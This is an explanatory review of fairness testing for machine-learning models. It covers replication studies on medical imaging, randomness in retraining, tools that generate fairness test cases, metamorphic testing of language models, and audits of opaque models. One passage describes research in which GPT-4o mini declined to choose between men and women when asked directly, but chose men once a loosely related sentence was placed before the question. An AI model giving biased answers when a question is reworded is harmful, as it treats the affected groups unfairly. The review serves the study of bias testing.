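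Yang and colleagues measured overall performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The models' AUROC in Boston correlated strongly with their AUROC elsewhere in all 16 combinations, which resembles the stable rankings on ImageNet. The correlations were less consistent for fairness gaps, the differences between groups in how often a model missed illness. The correlation between gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute. For collapsed lung with the intersection of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were positive but below 0.5.

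An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), gives the figures for one failure. A model trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.1 points that could have been chance. On the Boston data, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women than for men. It had risen by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 points among men.

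Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for selecting a model, using 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. The usual rule is to choose the model with the smallest fairness gap on the original dataset. Choosing the model whose internal representation of the X-ray contained the least information about the protected attribute led to smaller gaps on the external datasets.

The contrast between performance and fairness in these results comes partly from how each was measured. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. A gap in missed illness also depends on the score above which a patient is classified as ill, and a threshold that suits Boston may suit another hospital badly. Accuracy at a fixed threshold might have been less stable than AUROC. Sampling noise affects gaps more than overall scores, but it tends to pull correlations towards zero, so it cannot easily explain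 a correlation of −0.50 across dozens of models. The evidence on race is narrower than the rest because only one of the five external datasets recorded it.

### Subgroups that nobody recorded

A model's average score at a new hospital can hide differences between groups of patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divides patients at outside hospitals into those who resemble the patients used to develop the model and those who do not. Performance was markedly worse for the dissimilar patients in every case. They made up a substantial share of patients at three hospitals and a small share at two others, so each hospital's average score depended on its mix of patients as well as on the model.

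The same can happen inside the original test set. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded characteristics such as sex, age, race and type of image. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group the images by the model's predictions and by image features from a second, non-medical model. Accuracy across the 15 resulting subgroups ranged from 61% to 92%. The true positive rate ranged from 10% to 98%, compared with 39% to 60% across the recorded groups.

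Some of this spread follows from the method. Clustering partly on the model's predictions tends to group cases where those predictions are similar, and in the worst subgroup the model called nearly every heart enlarged. But the subgroups also differed in AUROC, from 0.67 to 0.89, and many had identifiable characteristics. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of tubes or other devices distinguished them more strongly than sex or ethnicity did. The records didn't explain other differences, such as a 24-point gap in true positive rate between two subgroups with similar profiles.

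These subgroups matter for fairness, though they are not protected groups and a gap between them is not in itself unfair. Protected groups can contain them in different proportions, and the proportions can change from one hospital to the next. If women at a second hospital more often have the kind of X-ray on which the model fails, a gap between women and men can appear there even though the first hospital's test found none. *KAISEN* lists three explanations for a fairness audit that finds no disparity, all of which produce the same printed result: there is no disparity, the auditor looked at the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small to reveal one.

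Test designers can sometimes foresee which differences will matter. In *Bias by Design?*, Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) looked for biases in the data that a Spanish research project was collecting on diseases of old age. Most participants lived in cities, because the hospitals were there. One study drew its patients from a private hospital, where patients tend to be wealthier. In a study of hearing loss, most participants had cochlear implants from the same manufacturer. A model trained on such data might do well on held-out participants from the same study but badly on rural patients, poorer patients or people with another make of implant.

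### New training runs

A tester can also keep the people and the place fixed and train the model again. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described a training procedure as underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. This could affect the fairness of the bank's model, which makes 36 errors in group A and 14 in group B. A retrained model that made 45 errors in group A and 5 in group B would also be 95% accurate, but its error rate would be 5% in both groups. Ordinary training reduces the total error without taking into account which group the errors fall in.

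Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, measured how much randomness in training affects fairness. They trained a small neural network 50 times on the income task from Ding and colleagues, using the same split into training and test data each time. Only the network's random starting values and the random order in which it processed the training cases differed between runs. They measured fairness by averaging the differences between men and women in true and false positive rates. This gap varied widely between runs, while the F1 score, a measure of overall performance, stayed within a much narrower range.

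Ganesh and colleagues next varied one chance element at a time. Most of the variation in fairness disappeared when they fixed the order of the training cases, but it was as large as before when they fixed the starting values and let the order vary. Within a single run, the fairness gap could change considerably from one pass through the data to the next, long after accuracy had settled. They traced this to the under-represented group, for whom the model's predictions were less certain and changed more easily with the most recent cases it had processed. By choosing the order for one final pass, they could narrow or widen the gap with little effect on overall performance. A dishonest developer could use the same technique to control the result of an audit.

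Changing the training data has similar effects. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) fits classifiers to different samples of 1,000 cases from the same source and finds that fairness measures vary greatly, particularly on a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), the researchers trained each model on a small subset of the data and evaluated it on the full population, so noise from a small test set could not explain any differences. On many datasets, models still varied much more in their demographic parity gaps than in their accuracy. The paper treats this as good news, since a company could retrain its model several times and keep a less discriminatory version with little loss of accuracy. It also cautions that models used in industry may behave differently.

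Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, looked at what retraining means for individuals. They resampled the training data 101 times, trained a model on each version and compared the predictions for every person in the test set. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

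Here B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of models that give each of the two possible answers. If 100 models all agree, self-consistency is 1. If they split 80 to 20, it is 0.68, and if they split evenly, it is about 0.5, so the person's result depends on which model the developer released. In COMPAS, the data on criminal defendants, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one of about 0.5.

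The average differences in error rates between racial groups on COMPAS were relatively small across the 101 models. Cooper and colleagues found that most of the standard benchmarks came close to fair once they accounted for this arbitrariness, even before they applied any method for reducing unfairness. Some gaps in earlier research may therefore have come from the model tested rather than the task. This is less reassuring for the people affected, because a court or bank normally uses one model, which may be one with a large gap. Testing the released model establishes its gap on the test population, within sampling error, but the result doesn't carry over to the next version. The bank therefore needs a new fairness test each time it retrains the model, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

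### New definitions and new contexts

A gap can also depend on the exact task. Researchers using the Adult data predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. That threshold was higher than the incomes of 76% of all people in the data's source population, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A model can therefore be right about most members of these two groups by predicting a low income. Ding and colleagues found that a standard model was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women. When they moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, the accuracy, the fairness gaps and the accuracy lost by removing those gaps all changed substantially. Hundreds of papers had drawn conclusions about fairness methods from data with only the $50,000 threshold.

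For language models, a few lines of text can change the result of a fairness test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked several models to assess job applicants. In a simplified setting that few employers would use, a short instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove differences by race and gender. When they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants.

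### Whether accuracy carries over better than fairness gaps

The retraining experiments give the clearest support for the view that accuracy is more stable. Ganesh and colleagues kept the people, the test set and the training data constant, yet the gap moved far more than the overall score. There is good reason to expect this, since training pushes every model towards high accuracy but nothing keeps the gap constant. The X-ray experiments suggest the same pattern at new hospitals, subject to the reservation about AUROC and thresholds.

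Other evidence shows that accuracy can fall on a new test set. The 11-point drops on ImageNet came from a test set designed to match the original. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that some models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) at outside sites, although the true positive rate stayed above 85% in most external tests. The ranking of models by overall performance did hold, both on ImageNet and in the X-ray experiments. A hospital can use such a ranking to choose between products, but it still won't know how often the chosen product will be wrong among its own patients.

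Ding and colleagues also found a case where fairness was more stable than accuracy. They trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on data from each year to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, while the demographic parity gap stayed essentially constant. Models they had adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018. They left the cause open, but one possible explanation is that demographic parity depends only on the model's predictions. If wages rise while people's jobs, ages and education stay much the same, more people will earn over $50,000 and the model will make more errors, but its predictions will hardly change. A gap in error rates could still change, because error rates also depend on people's actual incomes.

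Fairness gaps can also remain after a model's performance improves. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports a test, on an outside population, of an existing model for predicting prolonged opioid use. Retraining raised the model's AUROC, but disparities remained for Hispanic patients, patients previously exposed to opioids and patients with severe additional illnesses.

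These results suggest that a small fairness gap on one test set is weaker evidence of how a model will perform elsewhere than a high accuracy rank is. Whether the gap is less stable than accuracy itself depends on the fairness criterion and on what changes between test sets. Researchers also have much less evidence about gaps. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found that 27 had tested a model on data from a new centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 had compared results between groups of mothers. Five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points, and none of the 78 had set a fairness threshold in advance.

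### What laboratory repeats cannot show

Researchers can only repeat a test where suitable data exist. The X-ray experiments used public datasets, and Ding and colleagues describe their data as entirely US-centric. These hospitals and states are not a random sample of the places where companies sell AI systems, so "5 of 16" is not an estimate of how often fairness results will fail to hold elsewhere in practice.

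Testing in a new place also changes many things at once. The Colombian patients differed from the US patients in age, illness and photographs, so comparing only the two end results cannot show how much each difference contributed to the 12.86-point gap. The recorded outcomes may differ too, because, as Arias-Duart and colleagues point out, one hospital's diagnostic habits may not match another's. For example, if doctors at the second hospital underdiagnose women, the measured sex gap can change even though the model treats the same X-ray in the same way.

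Finally, these experiments use records of people whose cases are already closed, and nobody acts on the model's predictions. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested their models on data from other hospitals but not on patients awaiting a diagnosis. In a working system, a doctor may overrule the model more often for some patients than for others, and applicants may learn what leads to a favorable prediction. Evidence about these effects has to come from trials in real offices and clinics, such as Amsterdam's pilot of a model for checking welfare applications.

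## Software-testing experiments: generating test cases and defining a failure

The repeat experiments all used records of real people. Software engineers often test programs on invented inputs, because they can produce as many as they need. But an invented loan applicant has no repayment history, so a tester can't check whether the model was right to refuse the loan. The tester needs another way to decide which outputs count as failures.

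### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output passes or fails a test. For a payroll program, the oracle can be a comparison with the pay an accountant calculates by hand. The oracle problem arises when nobody knows what the output should be, or when finding out takes too much work. An accuracy test relies on labels, which people often have to supply.

Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models*, describe AITEST, an IBM tool that needs only black-box access to a model, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs. In ordinary software testing, a test case is usually one input. They had to define it as a set of inputs so that the tool could test fairness as well as accuracy:

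| Property | One test case | The test fails if | Needs a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One person | The prediction differs from the label | Yes |
| Individual fairness | Two people who differ only in protected attributes | The two predictions differ | No |
| Demographic parity | People from two groups | The ratio of favourable rates falls outside a chosen range (0.8 to 1.25 by default) | No |

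Chen and colleagues consider the oracle problem harder for fairness because the tester has to look at outputs from different groups together. This is true of group criteria. If a bank approves 67% of one group and 44% of another, no single refusal is the failure, and the bank can't tell from the rates alone which decisions to change. For individual fairness, the tester only has to compare the outputs for two similar applicants.

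Someone still has to choose the criterion. IBM's AIF360 toolkit alone offers more than 70 fairness measures. Chen and colleagues say the system's stakeholders have to negotiate the choice. Once they agree on a measure, calculating it is usually straightforward.

### Criteria that cannot all hold

Testers cannot avoid the choice by requiring a model to meet every criterion. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

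false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that is truly positive. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and the miss rate is the share of truly positive cases that the model marks as negative. Suppose a bank's model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 20% in two groups of 1,000 applicants, but half of one group would repay and only a fifth of the other:

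| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay and approved (miss rate 20%) | 400 | 160 |
| All approved (precision 0.8) | 500 | 200 |
| Would default but approved | 100 | 40 |
| Would default | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The false positive rates have to be 20% and 5%. To make them equal, the bank would have to let precision or the miss rate differ between the groups. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model approves no defaulters. A test suite that required all three rates to match would fail every imperfect model whenever base rates differed, and the failure would not be evidence of a bug.

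Accuracy tests also involve trade-offs, since a bank can usually approve more good borrowers only by approving more defaulters. But choosing which inequality between groups to accept is partly a moral and legal decision, as is setting a tolerance. The tester needs an answer before writing the oracle.

### Random sampling and causal pairs

Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues released in 2017, measures what they call causal discrimination: how often changing only a protected attribute changes the output. The user supplies the program, a description of valid inputs, a confidence level and a margin of error. Themis then works as follows:

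1. Choose a random value for every attribute and run the program on the result.
2. Change the protected attribute to each of its other values, keep everything else the same, and run the program again.
3. Count the input as a failure if any of the outputs differs from the first.
4. Repeat until the margin of error for the share of failures is small enough.

The last step uses the standard error of a proportion. In one experiment, Galhotra and colleagues used 99% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points. With those settings, estimating a failure rate near 10% takes about 240 random inputs. A group's size in the real population doesn't affect this number, because Themis can generate as many members of a rare group as it needs.

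Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 programs that predicted income or creditworthiness, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. One was a decision tree trained on the Adult census data and modified to avoid gender discrimination. On the random inputs, its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, so it nearly satisfied demographic parity. Yet changing gender alone reversed the prediction for 11.27% of inputs. The two figures imply that about 5.9% of inputs did better with one gender and 5.4% with the other, so the effects almost cancelled out in the group rates. Changing race reversed 38.4% of this program's predictions. Most of the programs that weren't designed for fairness had lower scores than the ones that were.

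The scores get harder to interpret when a test covers several attributes. For the same decision tree, changing some combination of gender, race and marital status reversed 77.2% of predictions. Galhotra and colleagues proved that adding an attribute to the set can never lower the score, because all the earlier changes are still possible. Part of the rise from 11% to 77% therefore comes from giving each input more chances to fail. Themis uses this theorem to save time. Once a set of attributes scores above the user's threshold, Themis skips every larger set that contains it. This reduced the number of causal tests by a factor of 26 on average (geometric mean), though by only 1.2 for some programs.

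### Searching near known failures

When failures are rare, most random inputs reveal nothing. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, built a tool called Aequitas that uses each failure to find others:

1. In the global search, draw random inputs, try every value of the protected attribute on each, and keep the inputs that fail. If 1% of all possible inputs fail, 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one.
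2. In the local search, take a failing input and change one unprotected attribute, such as weekly working hours, by one unit up or down.
3. Try every value of the protected attribute on the changed input, record whether it fails, and make the next change from there.
4. In the "fully directed" version, raise the probability of choosing attributes and directions that have already led to failures.

This works because most models give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the neighbours of a failing input are likely to fail too. Udeshi and colleagues tried Aequitas on six classifiers trained on about 32,000 census records to predict income, with gender as the protected attribute. They also estimated the true share of failing inputs by repeated random sampling. These are the results for four of the classifiers:

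| Classifier | Random tests that failed | Fully directed tests that failed | Estimated share of all possible inputs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed for fairness | 3.45% | 70.32% | 3.86% |
| Standard support vector machine | 0.18% | 1.22% | 0.33% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.90% | 0.39% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 34.98% | 8.84% |

The directed search was also faster, taking about three and a half minutes to find 10,000 failures in the neural network, compared with 103 minutes for random testing.

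### Following decision paths and gradients

Testers of ordinary software use symbolic execution to reach parts of a program that random inputs might miss. Suppose a program approves a loan if the applicant's income is above $30,000 and savings are above $5,000. An applicant with $40,000 in income and $8,000 in savings follows the path on which both conditions hold. The tool records the two conditions, reverses one and solves for an input that satisfies the new pair, such as the same income with savings of $2,000. It continues until it has tried every path or run out of time.

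A neural network has no readable conditions to reverse. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018) approximates such conditions with LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one's outputs near a single input. Here the simple model is a small decision tree, and the conditions along a branch are treated as the path. The search starts from varied training cases and changes the protected attribute of each to look for failures. To explore new regions, it reverses the tree's high-confidence conditions. After finding a failure, it reverses low-confidence conditions on unprotected attributes, because doing so is less likely to change the model's behaviour and so may lead to more failures of the same kind.

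Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with Themis on eight public datasets and reported that it generated 3.72 times as many test cases that exposed discrimination. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression model, which is far simpler than a deep neural network. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) argues that symbolic execution is too slow for complex deep-learning systems because solving the conditions requires heavy computation. The paper's alternative, ExpGA, searches for promising starting cases and then uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines inputs and keeps the best ones. ExpGA needs only the model's predicted probabilities, and in the paper's experiments it found failures faster than the earlier tools.

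A tester with white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters and internal activity, can search more directly. The gradient of a neural network shows how its output would respond to a tiny change in each input. Chen and colleagues describe a tool called ADF, which uses gradients to move an input towards the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from refusal to approval. Near the boundary, even a small effect of a protected attribute can reverse the decision. ADF then uses gradients again to look for more failures nearby. EIDIG, a later version, calculates gradients less often and uses the direction of earlier steps to help it avoid getting stuck. NeuronFair looks for neurons whose activity changes with the protected attribute and searches for inputs that increase the difference.

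### Metamorphic testing

Comparing pairs of applicants is an example of metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs produce outputs with the expected relationship. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same sine for 1.3 and π − 1.3. If the values differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into four steps: choose a source input, transform it into a follow-up input, run the system on both, and check the relation between the outputs.

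A passing result is weaker evidence than a failing one. A bank that refused every applicant would pass every pair test, because changing an applicant's ethnicity would never change the answer. A system can also pass by making the same wrong prediction for both applicants in a pair.

A failed fairness test still needs interpretation. The relation between sines follows from mathematics, but whether changing a protected attribute should leave the output unchanged depends on the task. A model that estimates the risk of prostate cancer, for example, should use the patient's sex. Galhotra and colleagues say that discrimination in their technical sense is not necessarily bad, and they leave developers to choose which attributes to test.

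### Language models

Zheng and colleagues found 93 studies published up to April 2026 that combined metamorphic testing with language models, 70 of which used it to test the models. The method suits systems that answer in free text, since a question can have many acceptable answers and no single correct label. But free text also makes answers harder to compare, because two good answers seldom match word for word and the tester has to decide how similar they must be. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, even at settings meant to remove randomness. A tester therefore needs to repeat identical prompts to measure how much the answers vary.

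Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a framework called CAFFE around such comparisons. It starts with 1,508 stereotypes from an existing dataset, each recorded as a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group. A language model turns each entry into pairs of prompts that differ only in the group, such as questions about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men. The tester sends both prompts to the model under test, and CAFFE scores the similarity of the answers. The pair fails if the score is below a threshold the tester has set.

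Parziale and colleagues report that CAFFE improved the detection of fairness violations by up to 60% over METAL, an earlier metamorphic testing tool. The figure refers to percentage points. These are the shares of tests that Llama 2, a model released in 2023, failed on three tasks:

| Task | METAL | CAFFE |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic text | About 32% | 94% |
| Judging sentiment | About 68% | 99% |
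| Answering questions | About 92% | 92% |

Parziale and colleagues took the METAL figures from its published results rather than running it again. The two tools used different prompts and ways of comparing answers, so the higher failure rates could come from a stricter test as well as better detection. The researchers had no independent record of which answers were unfair, so they could not tell how many of the additional failures were false alarms.

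The choice of similarity measure had an even larger effect. Parziale and colleagues applied several measures to the same answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with the same threshold of 0.9. With a measure based on which words tend to occur together, 75% of the pairs failed. With one based on numerical representations from the language model BERT, at most 6.3% failed. They adopted the word-based measure because it flagged the most failures most consistently, but a measure that is too sensitive would also do well by that standard. They acknowledge that answers can differ for good reasons. For example, a sensible answer about the lives of gay men might mention prejudice that straight men don't face. They leave the final judgement to the human tester.

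Another 2025 tool, Meta-Fair, uses language models to write its test prompts and to judge the answers. This saves labour, but the judging models may have biases of their own.

Other metamorphic tests keep the groups the same and change the wording around them. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) started with 385 questions that invite prejudice, such as whether men or women are lazier. They rewrote each question in six ways, including presenting it as hypothetical, reversing the attribute and swapping the order of the groups. GPT-4o mini declined to choose between men and women when asked directly, but chose men when a loosely related sentence came before the question. Across six models, the rewritten questions produced 5% to 26% more biased answers than the originals. A failure is easier to recognise here than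 in CAFFE, because choosing either group is already objectionable.

### Unrealistic people and untouched proxies

Changing one attribute while keeping the others fixed can create an impossible or very unlikely person. The Adult data include each person's household role, such as husband or wife, so changing only a husband's sex produces a female husband. The German Credit data, which Galhotra and colleagues also used, combine sex and marital status in one field. Changing that field can change both, so a resulting failure may be due to marital status rather than sex.

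Galhotra and colleagues point out that restricting tests to real-world inputs can hide discrimination, and any failing pair, even an unrealistic one, shows that the model responds to the attribute. But a bank has less reason to act on a failure that affects no one who is likely to apply. Themis therefore lets a tester supply inputs that represent the program's actual users, although Galhotra and colleagues did not evaluate this option.

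Later tools try to make the pairs more realistic. Chen and colleagues describe RULER, which allows small changes to the other attributes along with the protected one, and LIMI, which uses a generative model to stay close to the original data. A more demanding approach changes everything that the protected attribute influences. In a chest scan, for example, age affects the relative size of the organs, so an image edited to show an older patient should also show organs of the right size. The tester needs a causal model of how the attributes affect each other, and a mistake in that model can also produce unrealistic cases.

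Pair tests can also miss discrimination through proxies. In 2016 Amazon used software to choose which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery. Galhotra and colleagues recount that it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often while serving every neighbourhood around them. The software did not use race as an input, so a test that changed only race would have found no failures. Similarly, a bank could get a perfect score by removing ethnicity from its model's inputs, even if the model could infer it from postcodes. To detect this, a tester has to compare outcomes for real groups, which again requires knowing who belongs to them.

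### What a count of failures means

The Aequitas results show how much a failure count can depend on the search. For the support vector machine designed for fairness, 70% of the fully directed tests failed, but only about 4% of all possible inputs would fail. A regulator who took 70% as the model's failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of 18. The extra failures come from searching around inputs that had already failed, and many may be minor variations on the same case.

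Themis and Aequitas both draw their random inputs evenly from all possible combinations of attributes, including combinations that hardly anyone has, so the 4% doesn't measure the share of real applicants affected. That share could be much higher if the failures are concentrated among common types of applicant, or much lower if they are concentrated among rare ones. The 3.72-fold improvement that Agarwal and colleagues report measures how well their method finds failures, not how unfair the models were.

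An accuracy test would have the same problem if someone searched for errors near known errors. Accuracy testers usually avoid it by scoring a model on a random sample of real cases, and fairness testers can too if the sample includes enough people from each group. The difficulty comes from replacing the sample with a search, which testers often do because the sample is too small or lacks group labels.

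If a search for fairness failures finds none, it may not have covered enough cases. Software engineers have standard measures of coverage for ordinary programs, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests have run, but fairness testers have no agreed equivalent. Chen and colleagues found that research had concentrated on generating inputs and defining oracles, while other parts of the testing process, such as judging whether the tests are adequate, remained open problems. They also found no work that tested machine-learning libraries, or the parts of a system outside the model, for fairness bugs.

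Two of the tools offer substitutes. AITEST builds a decision tree that imitates the model and spreads its test cases evenly over the tree's branches. Its cases covered 50% more branches than random data did, but these are branches of the imitation, and the model itself may behave differently. CAFFE measures variety of vocabulary. It calculates the average information per word in the prompts for a stereotype and stops generating prompts when three in a row add almost nothing. Twelve prompts were enough for most stereotypes. This limits repetition, but prompts can use many different words and still describe similar situations, or leave out the situation in which the model would behave unfairly.

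### How far generated cases ease the shortage of data

Supporters of generated tests can reply that relying on too few real records is a more serious weakness than these. A hospital with records of only 30 uninsured Black patients can generate thousands more and check whether changing their race or insurance status changes the prediction. It doesn't need to label the cases or ask anyone about their ethnicity. Generated cases can also reach parts of a model that the available records miss. Aggarwal and colleagues report that AITEST found individual-fairness failures on about 16% more decision paths than held-out data did.

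This advantage applies mainly to individual fairness. An invented patient has no true diagnosis, so the hospital cannot use generated cases to check whether its model misses illness more often in one group. Demographic parity can be tested without diagnoses, but the result depends on how the tester chooses the invented people. If a bank gives the invented members of two groups the same range of incomes, their approval rates may match even though the rates for real applicants differ.

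Developers also need labels again when they use the failures to repair the model, because each failing input added to the training data needs an outcome for the model to learn. Udeshi and colleagues added some of these inputs and retrained their classifiers, which reduced the estimated share of failing inputs from 3.9% to 2.9% for the support vector machine designed for fairness. They suggest labelling the inputs by majority vote among several classifiers, but treat labelling as a separate problem. If those classifiers had all learned from the same biased records, their vote could carry the bias into the retrained model.

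## Experiments on opaque models: what outputs, explanations and internals reveal

Even thousands of generated tests cover only a tiny share of a bank's possible loan applicants. Testers of ordinary programs deal with this by working out which inputs a program handles the same way. A tester who reads the code of the loan program with the $30,000 income threshold can see that applicants earning $40,000 and $90,000 follow the same path if both have enough savings. One test on each path, plus a few at the boundaries, can therefore represent every applicant. The tester can also see that the program never uses the applicant's sex and, when it refuses someone, which condition failed.

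A neural network offers no such grouping. Each input affects the output through thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which applicants the network treats alike. A tester who sees it approve someone earning $40,000 can't assume it would approve an otherwise identical applicant earning $41,000. Felderer and Ramler point to adversarial examples, where a change to the input so slight that a person may not notice it causes a severe misclassification. They call this a new type of bug, unseen in conventional software.

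Testers of ordinary software often work without reading the code. Felderer and Ramler explain that they can do this because they have a specification, a statement of what the program should do, which tells them how to group inputs. A learned model is built from examples instead, so its opacity matters more, and choosing representative test inputs remains an open problem. Some researchers generate inputs that activate as many of a network's neurons as possible, but two inputs can activate the same neurons and still get different answers.

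A bank can estimate an upper limit on how often its model fails without dividing applicants into groups. If 300 randomly chosen applicants all pass a pair test, the bank can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its applicants would fail, however opaque the model is. But it can't tell who those applicants are. This hardly matters for an accuracy test, where the tester wants an average over everyone, but in a fairness test it matters a great deal whether the 1% are scattered at random or are mostly widows over 60.

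### What internals add to the measurement of a gap

Auditors often ask for white-box access, and companies resist in order to protect trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what such access is worth to an auditor who wants to estimate a demographic parity gap. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. Train 1,650 small neural networks, each on 5,000 cases from its own artificial population. Every case has five inputs, one of which records which of two groups the person belongs to.
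2. During training, penalise some networks for a gap between the groups and reward others for it, so that the finished networks have a wide range of gaps.
3. Send each network sets of 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries, half from each group, and record its responses.
4. Train another neural network, the probe, to estimate a network's gap from the queries and responses. Use 1,155 of the networks to train the probe, 242 to tune it and 253 to test it.
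5. Repeat with probes of different sizes and with different levels of access. At the lowest level the probe receives only yes-or-no predictions. Higher levels add the score behind each prediction and then the activity of the network's three hidden layers, one at a time.

Goyal and colleagues compared each estimate with the gap they had measured on 10,000 separate cases. An error of 0.10 means the estimate was off by 10 percentage points.

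| What the auditor gains | Reduction in the average error |
|---|---|
| More queries, with probes of at least 10,000 parameters | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| A larger probe | 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries |
| More access to the network | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Access beyond a model's outputs adds little to an estimate of a group gap, because the gap is the difference between the model's average predictions for two groups. The main uncertainty comes from people the auditor has not yet queried the model about. With four queries, two per group, each measured approval rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates, and adding internal activity hardly improved them.

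The networks in this experiment were tiny, and a real auditor wouldn't have 1,155 similar models with known gaps to train a probe on. A better probe might also extract more from the internals. But the explanation doesn't depend on these details, and it should hold for larger models too. Access to the model also wouldn't supply people's actual outcomes, which an auditor needs to measure a gap in true positive rates. But an auditor does need internals to check whether the outputs a company reports are genuine.

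### Whether explanations reveal a planted cause

Once a tester has found a gap, the next task is to explain it. Developers often use explanation methods to work out what a trained model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds:

- Feature attribution scores each pixel of an image for its relevance to the prediction, which produces a heat map.
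- Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the tester has defined in advance.
- Training point ranking lists the training cases that most influenced a prediction.

The researchers planted a signal in the training images so that they would know which models relied on it. In one experiment, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate the age category of the bones. Other experiments used stripes or a blurred background as the signal, and knee X-rays or photographs of dogs as the images. The researchers counted a model as relying on the signal only if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to the category it had been paired with, and as normal only if it switched fewer than 10%.

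The heat maps highlighted the tag when it was present. In the bone-age task, their average similarity to the correct explanation ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four attribution methods, on a scale where 1 means identical. But the heat maps of normal models also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, even though those models ignored it. A tester who relied on the maps could therefore wrongly conclude that a normal model used the tag. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background. Concept activation gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but only if the tester thought to test for them, and it also failed on the blur.

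Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for a classifier that relied on a planted signal:

| Explanation shown | Participants who received no warning | Participants warned about possible spurious signals |
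|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who both received a warning and saw the concept scores rejected the defective model. The other explanations made participants more doubtful, but not always for the right reason. Without a warning, those who saw training point rankings gave the normal model a median rating of 3 as well.

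*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown signals and that researchers have no agreed way to compare the methods. Even so, the experiments suggest that explanations are better for checking a suspicion than for producing one. A fairness tester usually knows which protected attribute to check but not which proxy the model has learned. For example, researchers had to suspect that face classifiers relied on makeup before they could test for it.

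### The search for what reveals race in a medical image

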